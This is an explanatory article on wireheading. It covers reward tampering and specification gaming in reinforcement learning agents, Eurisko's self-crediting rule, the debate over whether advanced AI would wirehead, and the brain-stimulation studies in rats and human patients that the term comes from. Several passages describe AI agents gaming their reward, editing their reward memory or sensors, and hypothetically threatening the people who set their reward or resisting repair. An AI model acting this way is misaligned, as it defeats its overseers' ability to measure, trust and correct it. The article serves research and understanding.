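# Wireheading in reinforcement learning agents: brain stimulation, control of the reward signal, and proposals for safe incapacitation

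## What wireheading means and where the word comes from

Wireheading is when an agent gets reward by controlling the reward signal, or the inputs to that signal, instead of doing the task its designers wanted the reward to encourage. Artificial intelligence researchers apply the word mainly to reinforcement learning systems, which learn from reward. They borrowed it from stories about people who run electric current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Those stories drew on 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres.

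Suppose a sensor reads the final position of each game a chess program plays, then sends the program 1 point for a win and 0 for anything else. The designers expect the program to earn more points by getting better at chess. But the program can also send commands to the sensor, and it comes across one that makes the sensor report a win whatever is on the board. From then on it gets a point after every game, including those it loses. The learning process is still working as designed, since it made behaviour that earned more points more likely.

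A program like that is no use to its owners. Researchers disagree about whether a much more capable one would also endanger them. Once it controlled its reward, it might sit idle, or it might try to stop anyone from repairing the sensor. A few researchers have proposed using idleness as a safety measure, by building AI systems so that one that grows too capable takes control of its own reward and stops acting.

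### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour followed by higher reward becomes more likely. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) adopts the standard picture, in which an agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a number $r_t$, usually between 0 and 1. This number is the reward signal. The reward function is the rule or program that produces it. For the chess program, the reward function is the rule "1 for a win, 0 otherwise", together with the code that applies it.

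The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Training adjusts those probabilities.

An agent that cared only about the next reward would play terrible chess, so the quantity to maximise is a sum over the future, called the return:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. A point of reward ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. One point per step forever adds up to 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. So an agent with a high discount factor will go a long time without reward to reach a richer stream of it later, and working out how to capture a sensor often involves this trade-off.

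### Reward signal, intended reward and utility

The reward signal is the number the agent receives. The intended reward, which papers often call the true reward, is the number the designers would give if they correctly measured what they wanted. Majha and colleagues borrow the example of a cleaning robot that receives a negative reward when it sees disorder and zero when it sees none. In a clean room with the camera running, the reward signal and the intended reward are both zero. If the room is filthy and the camera is covered, the robot still receives zero, although the intended reward is well below zero.

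Better measurement narrows this gap but does not close it permanently. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent with access to its own reward function can corrupt even a perfect one.

Utility differs from reward, though the literature often conflates them. A utility function is a score that the agent assigns to states of the world, and the agent can use it without receiving any signal. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes at length an example that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave in 2008. In the example, a chess machine's utility is the total number of games it will win in the future, and it tracks its wins with a counter in memory. The machine could simply increase the counter. But when it evaluates that action using its model of the world, it predicts that a version of itself with this habit would spend its time increasing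 the counter and win fewer games. That outcome is bad under its current utility function, so it leaves the counter alone.

The chess program with the sensor has no such reason to hold back, because its only goal is to get points. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, makes the same distinction. In the original experiment, a rat's action sent current to its brain and so raised its reward. A reinforcement learning agent that acts to raise its observed reward is an exact analogue, but an agent with no reward signal has nothing that corresponds to the wire.

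### Wireheading and reward hacking

Reward hacking is the wider class, and it includes any unintended way of getting high reward, whether or not the agent interferes with the machinery that computes the reward. In a well-known case from 2016, a system learning to play a boat-racing game found a spot on the course where it could pick up a stray reward again and again, and it circled there without ever reaching the finishing line. It didn't alter the score counter or the scoring rules, but the rules were a poor description of what the designers wanted. By contrast, a cleaning agent that finds the address in its own memory where its reward is stored could write in the highest possible value even if the scoring rules were flawless.

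Majha and colleagues call the boat's behaviour specification gaming and the memory edit wireheading. They conjecture, without proof, that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals is one or the other. An AI usually wireheads by changing the reward function, its inputs or its output, and many papers now call this "reward tampering" instead.

Where an agent would tamper depends on how its designers compute reward. If reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent can gain by altering the reward signal or the reward function, but not by faking its observations. If the reward function uses observations, as it nearly always must in practice, the agent can also gain by falsifying them or changing the process that generates them. Designers can also compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. A cleaning robot built this way has no reason to cover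 its camera, because doing so would not make it believe the dirt is gone. But its beliefs are stored in memory, so it could edit them directly or replace the routine that updates them with one that always returns favorable beliefs.

Majha and colleagues tried four of these routes in a simulation where an agent searches a small grid for a dispenser of reward. Stepping on one special tile alters the agent's machinery. In the simplest version, the tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes failed to notice that it was worth doing. The simulation is simple and its designers included the shortcut on purpose, but it shows that wireheading requires some competence.

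The boundary of wireheading is harder to draw outside a grid. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tested it with a series of cases, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020), about an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. Armstrong considers the AI to be clearly wireheading if it rewrites its own reward counter, alters the wire that feeds the counter, or threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire. He says the same if it takes over all the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure, or if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, even though the barometers in the domes give accurate readings. But if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise everywhere, and Armstrong no longer considers this wireheading, although the designers would be appalled.

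Armstrong's explanation is that in the clear cases, the AI takes control of a measuring system much smaller than the thing it measures, whereas changing the carbon dioxide in the whole atmosphere is a manipulation on the same scale as the goal. This gives a usable test, though Armstrong accepts that it has no sharp boundary. If the domes grew until they merged into a single dome around the planet, wireheading would at some point become an odd way of doing the job. The test also depends on what people want. If the owners of a game-playing system care only about the score, a system that takes control of the scoreboard has done what they asked.

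By this test, a student who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade is wireheading, but a school that drills its pupils for the exam is not, because drilling is still a kind of teaching. Armstrong thinks the racing boat probably isn't wireheading either, because driving around and hitting targets is most of what that game involves. The same trick in a game about running a city would look more like wireheading to him.

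Because no clear boundary separates wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking, researchers are unlikely to find a method that prevents wireheading in general without also preventing other kinds. But tampering with a specific component, such as a reward function stored in a particular place, is defined clearly enough that designers can try to prevent it.

### Niven's droud and its successors

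The best-known fictional wirehead is Owen Jennison, in Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy". The story appeared in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy* as "The Organleggers" and took its present title in reprints, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). It is set in 2123. In the opening, which AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* listing reproduces, the detective Gil Hamilton is called to a Los Angeles apartment where Jennison, an old friend, sits dead and grinning in an armchair. A cylinder in the top of his head is plugged into a wall socket. This is a droud, "a current addict's transformer", and Jennison starved to death while the current stimulated his brain.

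People in Niven's future have little sympathy for such deaths. According to SFF Remembrance, anyone who gets a droud knows that addiction will follow, so people addicted to the current are generally thought to have only themselves to blame. But Hamilton does not believe his friend Jennison would have chosen this, and he is right that Jennison didn't. Someone used the current to murder him.

Niven later invented the tasp, a device that stimulates the pleasure centre from a distance, without an implant, and is important to the plot of *Ringworld* (1970). People in his stories regard using a tasp on somebody without consent as a violation. AISafety.info's introductory article, *what is wireheading*, describes an agent with a counter in its head that determines how satisfied it is, and calls the agent wireheaded if something reaches in and raises the counter. By that definition, a tasp's victim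 is wireheaded, but most of the AI literature uses the term for an agent that raises its own counter.

Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972) comes closer than Niven's fiction to showing how a learning system might come to wirehead. Surgeons implant forty electrodes in Harry Benson's brain to control his seizures. Some of the stimulation is pleasurable, and his body begins to produce more seizures in order to receive it. Benson never decides to do this, and nobody tampers with the device, which keeps responding to seizures as its makers intended. By the distinctions above, his case is therefore more like the racing boat than the droud.

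*Omni* published Spider Robinson's story "God Is an Iron" in May 1979, and it became the second chapter of his novel *Mindkiller* (1982). Karen Scholz, one of the novel's main characters, has tried to kill herself by leaving the current on, since constant stimulation overrides the desire for food and drink. In Niven's *The Ringworld Engineers*, also published in 1979, a central character is a former addict trying to stay off the wire.

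These writers started from a laboratory finding about rats and levers and imagined how people with the same habit would live. Their wireheads are addicts whom other people judge, and a few manage to quit. Others die because they stop looking after themselves, though the current itself does them no obvious injury. Some of these details have since entered accounts of the science. In Niven's stories, rats ignore food until they die, and Yampolskiy reports much the same thing as fact. But Niven invented the man who starves over several weeks in a room with a kitchen. He also more or less invented the popular image of a wirehead as inert and harmless to everyone else, although an agent need not be inert to meet the definition of wireheading.

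Which story first printed the word "wirehead" remains unsettled. Reference works often credit Niven with coining it in the 1969 novella, but only the term "current addict" appears in its opening pages. Yampolskiy, like Majha and colleagues, traces the word to the rat experiments. A dictionary of programmers' slang, in the entry on Lysator's *wirehead* page, defines a wirehead as a hardware hacker, especially one who works on communications equipment, and says the word probably comes from science-fiction slang for a brain-stimulation addict. The name for this laboratory practice most likely came from fiction.

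### How AI researchers took up the idea

Wireheading occurred in AI programs before the field had a word for it. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat built a program called Eurisko to make discoveries in many fields by changing its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule that arose did nothing except find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. It earned a very high rating because it seemed to have contributed to every good result.

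In 1983, Lenat described another failure: he would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own standards to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, so it could meet them by doing nothing for the rest of the night. To prevent this, Lenat separated the code that judged results from the code Eurisko could modify.

Yampolskiy presents both episodes as wireheading, and they are the only historical examples in his 2014 survey. The term fits them loosely, since Eurisko was not a reinforcement learning agent and received no reward signal, though its ratings played a similar role. The rule that claimed credit also had no plan to deceive anyone, and survived because it scored well. The overnight shutdowns are more suggestive for later work, because in those cases the program corrupted its own standards and then stopped.

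Omohundro's 2008 paper combined the word with the argument. He listed protecting one's own preferences among the basic drives he expected advanced AI systems to have, and concluded that "AIs will work hard to avoid becoming wireheads". He illustrated this with his chess machine. He also described human counterparts, a set of examples that Yampolskiy adopts and extends. People who counterfeit money, cheat in exams or pay for favourable product reviews all pursue the measure directly and skip the work it stands for.

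By the time of Yampolskiy's survey, most researchers who had written on the question agreed with Omohundro that a sufficiently advanced machine would not wirehead itself. They all reasoned that an agent judges any change to itself by its current goals, and that changing those goals would nearly always make them harder to achieve. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and Gandhi refuses it because he does not want to kill people.

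Yampolskiy doubts this for several reasons, some better than others. One is that an agent that predicts the effects of changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy will get one such decision in a hundred wrong, so a superintelligent machine that makes trillions of decisions a second will "go astray as soon as it is turned on". He counts every decision as one about self-modification and every mistake as dangerous. But an agent that rejected any change it could not confidently predict would make most of its errors by refusing harmless ones.

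His point about the pill is stronger. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but a real agent finds a pill with no label and can only analyse it and guess. Caution helps here too, but an agent that improves itself has to take some pills, and its present goals cannot protect it from effects it fails to foresee.

Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent which fully understood its own design might conclude that its purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and might then swap its goals for easier ones. Omohundro's machine has no such purpose, because its utility function counts games won, and it would win fewer if it switched to easier goals. It is hard to see where a wish to fulfil goals of any kind would come from unless designers had built it in.

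Omohundro's argument looks sound if, as he himself requires, the machine correctly represents "games of chess" and "winning" in its internal model. Yampolskiy concedes that many experts expect future systems to distinguish a goal from the measure of it, but he says that the simple reinforcement learning agents of his day did not, and that they did wirehead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can build or train an agent that meets Omohundro's condition.

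People are the obvious counterexample, since they can foresee what a drug will do to them and some take it anyway. Yampolskiy answers that people have no explicit reward function and acquire their goals more or less arbitrarily, so for someone without a strong purpose, wireheading is as valid an activity as any other. He calls someone with a cause they would not give up for anything "wirehead proof". His evidence is thin. He cites a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, but this is weak evidence about machines with explicit goals, and he treats drug use as a form of wireheading throughout. How well drug use stands in for wireheading depends on what direct electrical stimulation does to the brain.

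## How Olds and Milner's rats stimulated their own brains

Niven and others borrowed a laboratory finding made at McGill University in Montreal in late 1953. Researchers now call it brain stimulation reward, meaning that an animal will work to receive electric current at certain sites in its brain. When rats could press a lever for the current, some gave up food, but others lost interest in the lever within a day. The result depended mostly on where the electrode was and when the rat had a chance to eat. Yampolskiy repeats a simpler, popular version in which rats press the lever and ignore food until they die.

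### A misplaced electrode

James Olds arrived at McGill with a doctorate from Harvard and no experience working with animals or brains. Donald Hebb, who ran the psychology department, asked a graduate student named Peter Milner to train him. Milner (2014) recalls that he and another student, Seth Sharpless, had already looked for a reward system in the rat brain and failed. They suspected it was in the reticular formation, a brainstem network that controls arousal. But when they stimulated this area in rats exploring a maze, almost all the rats avoided the places where they had been stimulated.

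Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes the theory dominant at the time of the rat experiments, which held that reward is only relief. Hunger or injury greatly increases stimulation in the nervous system, and the animal learns whatever behaviour reduces it. On this view, stimulating the brain further should act as a punishment, and a group at Yale had just shown that cats would avoid current at some sites in the brain.

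Olds aimed his first electrode at the reticular formation too. He then let the rat wander and used a hand switch to give it a brief pulse of current whenever it went to a particular corner. The rat kept going back. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's 1956 description of what happened next. Olds at first thought the rat was returning out of curiosity. On the second day he began giving a pulse whenever it stepped towards a different corner, and it reached that corner within five minutes. On a T-shaped platform, the rat learned to turn right for current, then left when Olds switched sides. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put mash at the ends of both arms. The rat walked halfway down the right arm, to the point where the current came on, and never went on to the food.

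Milner and Sharpless, who had stimulated the same region and seen rats avoid the stimulation, were sceptical. They told Olds they would believe him if the rat would work for the current in a Skinner box, a small chamber in which an animal presses a lever to get a reward. The department didn't own one, so Milner built one. The first rat tested in it took two to five minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, but a single pulse, given without a lever press, started it pressing again.

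Milner then tried to get the same result in another rat, using the coordinates Olds had given him, but could not, because the first rat's electrode was not at those coordinates. An X-ray of that rat's head showed the tip near the septal area, in the forebrain, far forward of its target. Milner guessed that Olds had bent the outer end of the electrode before the dental cement set, which tipped the inner end forward. Infection had spoiled the rat's brain for autopsy by the time it died, so nobody knows exactly which cells the electrode had stimulated.

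Norgren (2015), a former graduate student in Olds's laboratory, writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that the discovery was only partly luck. Physiologists had been stimulating these parts of the brain for years. In 1936 two of them tested more than 400 sites in cats and found three that made the cats purr. All three were in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found that rats would press fastest for the least current. The physiologists were studying convulsions. Olds had trained in the psychology of learning, so he recognized the effect of reward when a rat kept returning to a corner.

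### The 1954 experiment

The *Montreal Star* announced the discovery of a brain "pleasure area" on its front page in March 1954. Olds and Milner (1954) reported it to other scientists nine months later, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. They thought the newspaper story was overblown and wrote to the *Star* to say so.

SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students, describes the experiment. Olds and Milner used 15 male hooded rats weighing about 250 grams each. They implanted electrodes under anaesthetic, at different sites in different animals, and allowed three days for recovery. Pressing the lever delivered between 0.5 and 5 volts, set for each rat at a level just strong enough to affect its behaviour. Each day's testing was three hours with the current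 on, followed by half an hour with it off. Testing lasted two to four days, but the analysis used only each rat's first six hours with the current on, so that every rat contributed equally. Afterwards the experimenters killed the rats and examined their brains under a microscope to find out where each electrode had been.

Olds made the lever so large and low that a rat could hardly avoid stepping on it. Every rat therefore pressed it fairly often by accident, so its rate of pressing could fall if the current was unpleasant.

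Olds and Milner divided each session into 30-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat responded at least once. The results by site were:

| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
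| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The four septal rats pressed through most of the session and largely stopped when the current was turned off. The current made little difference to how often the rats with electrodes in the hippocampus, corpus callosum and caudate nucleus pressed. The two medial geniculate rats did not press in any counted interval while the lever was live, but pressed fairly often once it was dead, which suggests they disliked the current. The medial geniculate is a relay for hearing, and Milner notes that stimulating sensory pathways is usually unpleasant. The two tegmental rats differed so much from each other that their figures are weak evidence about the site.

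Most of these sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the table is a poor map of the brain. It is much better evidence that the septal effect was real, because each rat served as its own comparison and the difference was very large. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes the paper's conclusion that the current's control over the septal animals was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used". The scoring method could not show how extreme this control was, since a rat that pressed once in 30 seconds got the same score as one that pressed 60 times.

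### Thousands of presses an hour

While still at McGill, Olds and his wife Marianne began mapping the sites of reward and punishment in the rat brain, and they continued in Los Angeles after moving there in 1955. By 1958 he was counting individual presses. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat had to release the lever and press again to get more. Rats whose lever did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. They pressed more at first mainly because the lever was under the only opening they could look out of. Stimulation at a rewarding site produced at least 200 presses in the first hour.

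Rats pressed far more often when the current went to the best sites. Olds reports around 5,000 presses an hour for the posterior hypothalamus and up to 7,000 for part of the tegmentum, compared with 400 to 1,100 for the anterior hypothalamus and as few as 200 for the front of the forebrain. A later review from the University of Michigan, *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, gives 10,000 an hour for the lateral hypothalamus, or nearly three presses a second.

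In an early survey of 76 electrodes scattered through the midbrain and forebrain, rats worked for the current at 36, nearly half, and avoided it at 11. At the other 29 it had no effect on motivation. The 36 sites were hard to explain under the theory that reward is relief, because the current there added excitation to the brain and the rats worked to get more of it.

Press rate is an imperfect measure of how much a rat values the current. Milner points out that above a certain strength, more current makes rats press more slowly, yet they choose the stronger current over a weaker one when offered both.

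Olds used a maze to test two explanations sceptics had for the pressing. One was that the current merely agitated the rat, which kept hitting the lever because the rat and lever were large and the box was small. The other was that each pulse left something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. Eight rats ran for current and seven for food, all after 24 hours without eating. The current group learned almost as fast as the food group and ended up running just as fast. On the first run of each day, before any current, the current group's average time fell from over 100 seconds on day one to about 50, 30 and then 12. Agitation would not have taught them the route, and an itch from the previous day's current would have had to last overnight.

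Milner, however, recalled that most rats, even the most vigorous pressers, ignored the lever when they returned to the box the next day and needed a free pulse before they would press it. Olds's maze runners needed no such reminder. The two findings may reflect different sites or tasks, but they suggest that an animal can press thousands of times in an afternoon and still not seek out the lever at the start of the next day.

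Rats would endure painful shocks to keep stimulating themselves. In Olds's obstruction box, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more pulses at another. The experimenter increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats running for stimulation endured far more painful shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without it. Olds concluded that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. In his later retrospective, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he reported a fourfold difference in tolerated shock, and added that rats would press one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to a second one that delivered the current.

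### Some electrodes satisfied the rats

When Olds tested rats for an hour a day, they stimulated themselves at the same rate for as many days or months as he continued. One rat kept its rate steady every day for eight months at currents up to 15 times the minimum needed, which persuaded Olds that the current was not damaging the cells responsible.

Olds also gave rats continuous access to the lever for 48 hours. A rat with an electrode in the anterior hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds found this typical of hypothalamic sites, where rats continued "as long as physiological endurance permitted". Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, states that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. In Olds's 1958 article, the record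 showing that rate comes from daily one-hour sessions.

Rats with electrodes in the forebrain behaved quite differently. One with a septal electrode pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. Olds called this genuine satiation, and he saw nothing like it at hypothalamic sites. Rats could become satiated with septal stimulation even though the 1954 paper had found its control over behavior "extreme".

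Hunger also changed how rewarding the current was, but only at some electrode sites. Olds tested rats on alternate days, hungry one day and full the next, and raised the current in steps every eight minutes. One rat pressed three times as much when hungry at 10 microamperes and no more than usual at any other level. In the hypothalamus, all the large effects of hunger came from electrodes towards the back. Testosterone affected pressing at other sites. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus would press for 15 microamperes after a testosterone injection but would not press even for 55 without one. Among 16 rats tested for both effects, those that pressed more when hungry tended to press less when given testosterone, and vice versa.

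Olds took this to mean that the brain has separate reward systems for food, sex and so on, and that an electrode activates whichever is nearest. Sixteen animals with electrodes in five regions are limited evidence for this, but the results are hard to reconcile with a single pleasure centre that works the same way whatever the animal needs.

The effect extends beyond rats. Several groups tested monkeys, including Bursten and Delgado (1958) in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, monkeys, like rats, found stimulation along the pathway through the lateral hypothalamus intensely rewarding, while stimulation in the older parts of the cortex gave weaker and more variable results. Doctors have also implanted electrodes in human patients, whose reports are evidence about whether the stimulation is pleasant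 or only compelling.

### Did the rats starve?

The popular claim seems to combine Olds's marathon sessions with a different kind of experiment, in which a rat had to choose between electrical stimulation and food. In the marathon sessions, rats kept pressing until they were exhausted, but the one whose record Olds shows then slept and started again.

The starvation result comes from studies that restricted when and where a rat could eat. In *Brain Stimulation Reward*, Shizgal cites a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy in which the only food was in the chamber with the lever. When the current was strong, the rats worked for it instead of eating and starved themselves. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes a similar experiment. The rats had 45 minutes a day in a box with a food pedal, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When the experimenter added a second pedal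 for brain stimulation, they quickly gave up food almost entirely. Olds writes that they would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in.

The short mealtime caused much of the harm in these experiments, though the hungry rat that stopped short of the mash in 1953 is further evidence that stimulation can keep a rat from eating. A rat that spends 45 minutes at the stimulation pedal loses its food for the whole day, and a rat pressing once or twice a second has little time to eat. If food is always available, an animal that presses for hours can still eat when it stops. The rats in the 1954 study had normal access to food outside the box, and Olds could hardly have tested his animals for months if an hour a day at the lever had put them off eating.

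When Olds stimulated rats on a fixed schedule with food in front of them, current at some points in the hypothalamus made them eat more, so the current itself does not abolish appetite. Rats usually pressed at extremely high rates for stimulation at those points too. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every animal that ate in response to the current also pressed for it at a high rate. A rat stimulated at these sites might therefore eat more when someone else controlled the current but neglect its food when it controlled the current itself. Stimulation at other points, usually nearer the midline, sometimes reduced eating.

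Stimulation displaced eating when the current was strong and the rat had to choose between the lever and its only meal of the day. The site probably mattered too, since a rat stimulated in the forebrain that tires of the lever still has time to eat. Rats could starve under those conditions, but rats that could also eat at other times did not face that risk.

Shizgal suggests that the appetite for current can outlast the appetite for food because eating fills the stomach and provides nutrients that the body registers, while pressing the lever leaves nothing in the body to signal that the animal has had enough. Experiments with sugar solution support this explanation, since nutrients accumulating in the gut reduce the rewarding effect of sugar far more than that of the current.

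### The lever as a reward channel

The current rewards the rat but provides none of the usual benefits of a reward, such as food or a chance to reproduce. The same gap between the reward signal and the intended reward opened up when the chess program learned to control its sensor, though in the rat's case the designer is, loosely speaking, evolution.

Some neuroscientists think the resemblance goes deeper. In the 1990s Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski noticed that certain brain cells, which release the chemical dopamine, fire much as a standard reinforcement learning method would predict. In that method, called temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the return it can expect from each situation $s$. After each step it computes an error:

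$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If things turn out better than predicted, the error $\delta_t$ is positive and the agent raises its estimate for the situation it was just in. Once the predictions are accurate, the error averages zero and learning stops.

On their proposal, the electrode makes dopamine cells fire and the brain treats the burst as a positive error. Every press then appears to have gone better than expected, however high the expectation already was, so the estimated value of pressing keeps climbing. Shizgal calls the rat "the victim of a hallucination of value". He also points out that the proposal has difficulty explaining why experienced rats consistently prefer a stronger current. If the estimate climbs with every pulse, weak and strong currents should both eventually raise it to its maximum, leaving an experienced rat with no preference between them.

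The proposal still works if the current reaches the dopamine cells indirectly, through other cells, as the evidence suggests. The rat's prediction could then gradually cancel the burst, and the estimate would settle at a level that depended on the strength of the current. In the equation, the electrode would raise the reward signal, $r_t$, instead of directly forcing up $\delta_t$ as in the original proposal. Only the revised version closely matches the captured sensor, which sends a false reward into an otherwise normal learning process.

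The rat did much less than the chess program to create its shortcut. Olds drilled the hole, ran the wire and built a lever that a rat could hardly avoid, just as Majha and colleagues put the special tile in their grid. The rat had to discover what the lever did, but it did not have to find a weakness in the apparatus or work out how to exploit one.

A rat with an electrode at a good hypothalamic site was also extremely busy, because each press gave it at most half a second of current and it had to press again for more. Niven's current addict, by contrast, sits in a chair while the droud supplies the current. The rat might not have preferred a continuous supply, though. Milner reports that rats able to control how long the current lasted switched it off after a few seconds, and then seemed compelled to switch it back on. An AI that could set its reward to the maximum once and leave it there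 would have no such reason to keep acting.

The rats would cross a painful grid to reach the lever. But they never had to secure the supply of current or keep anyone from cutting it off, because the experimenters maintained the equipment and decided when a session ended. When the current stopped, the first rat in Milner's box could not restore it, and after about seven presses it went to sleep.

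## Human patients, and the difference between craving and pleasure

Researchers can measure how hard a rat will work at a lever for electrical brain stimulation, but only human patients can report what it feels like. A few patients have controlled the stimulation themselves. Some described pleasure. One, who could use her stimulator all day, begged other people to limit her access to it.

### Robert Heath's patients

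The psychiatrist Robert Heath founded Tulane University's department of psychiatry and neurology in New Orleans in 1949 and began implanting electrodes in patients' brains a year later. Most of these patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. Heath left the electrodes in place for days at first and later for years. He was especially interested in the septal area, where Olds and Milner found their strongest effect in rats, and claimed that stimulating it could relieve depression, delusions and homicidal mania.

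*When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment, published by Heath's group in 1963, in which a patient stimulated his own brain. The patient, a 35-year-old man, had electrodes in eight brain structures, which the researchers classed as rewarding or aversive. He had a lever and a button, each connected to one electrode, and the researchers kept changing the connections and the strength of the current. They were copying experiments that had made animals' behaviour predictable, and the article treats their experiment as an obvious case of mind control.

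Heath's best-known patient is a 24-year-old man called B-19, whom he described in two papers in 1972, one written with Charles Moan. B-19 had a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse. For limited periods Heath gave him a push-button device that could stimulate several regions of his brain, and B-19 soon concentrated on the septal area. He stimulated it 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018) puts his top rate at 500 an hour, or once every seven seconds. That is half the rate of Olds's septal rat and far below the rates rats reached at the best hypothalamic sites.

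B-19 said he felt pleasure, alertness and goodwill, along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. He protested each time the staff took the device away and pleaded for a few more presses. His words are the main evidence from Tulane that septal stimulation feels good, but Heath is the one who reported them, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and "reading what he wanted into the data". The press counts are harder to misread, but they don't show what B-19 felt or whether he would have tired of the button, as Olds's septal rat did when it had the lever all day.

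*The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews milder results from other surgeons who stimulated the septal area. In 1967 Gol tried stimulation on six patients in severe pain. All tolerated it well, but only one got satisfactory relief. Schvarcz reported partial relief in 12 of 19 patients, with a feeling of well-being and relaxation at higher intensities. Tasker noted flushing, tingling and nausea. These effects seem unlike the ecstasy that Niven's current addicts feel.

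Heath also used the current to try to change B-19's sexual orientation. B-19 was gay and found the idea of sex with women repugnant. Heath showed him a heterosexual pornographic film, then paid a woman $50 to have sex with B-19. During the encounter, Heath stimulated B-19's septal area, and wires ran from B-19's head to recording instruments. Heath declared the experiment a success and said that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on his claim that B-19 remained heterosexual.

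The psychiatric manual of the time listed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation", so Heath's aim was less strange then than it looks now. His choice of subject, though, is hard to defend by any standard. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) adds that hospitals had repeatedly admitted him for suicidal depression, so his consent is doubtful. The experiment is also poor evidence about reward, because Heath needed the current to be powerfully pleasurable for his treatment to work, and he himself recorded whether it was.

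proto.life reports pleading like B-19's in patients who have since received deep brain stimulation, the modern form of the treatment, for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Animals may resist disconnection more forcefully. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the device delivering their current. In the story, an experimenter could not pull the device from a monkey's grip, and a mechanic at the air-force base solved the problem with a motor built to retract an aircraft's landing gear.

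### A stimulator with a dial

In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986) described a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full power. The bursts aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm.

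At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued even though the stimulation caused episodes of abnormally rapid heartbeat. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break.

Unlike Olds's rats, this woman could receive continuous stimulation without pressing anything. She kept adjusting the dial anyway, and she frequently tampered with the device to push the current above its limit. Her attempts to raise the limit on a signal she already controlled are close to what AI researchers mean by reward tampering.

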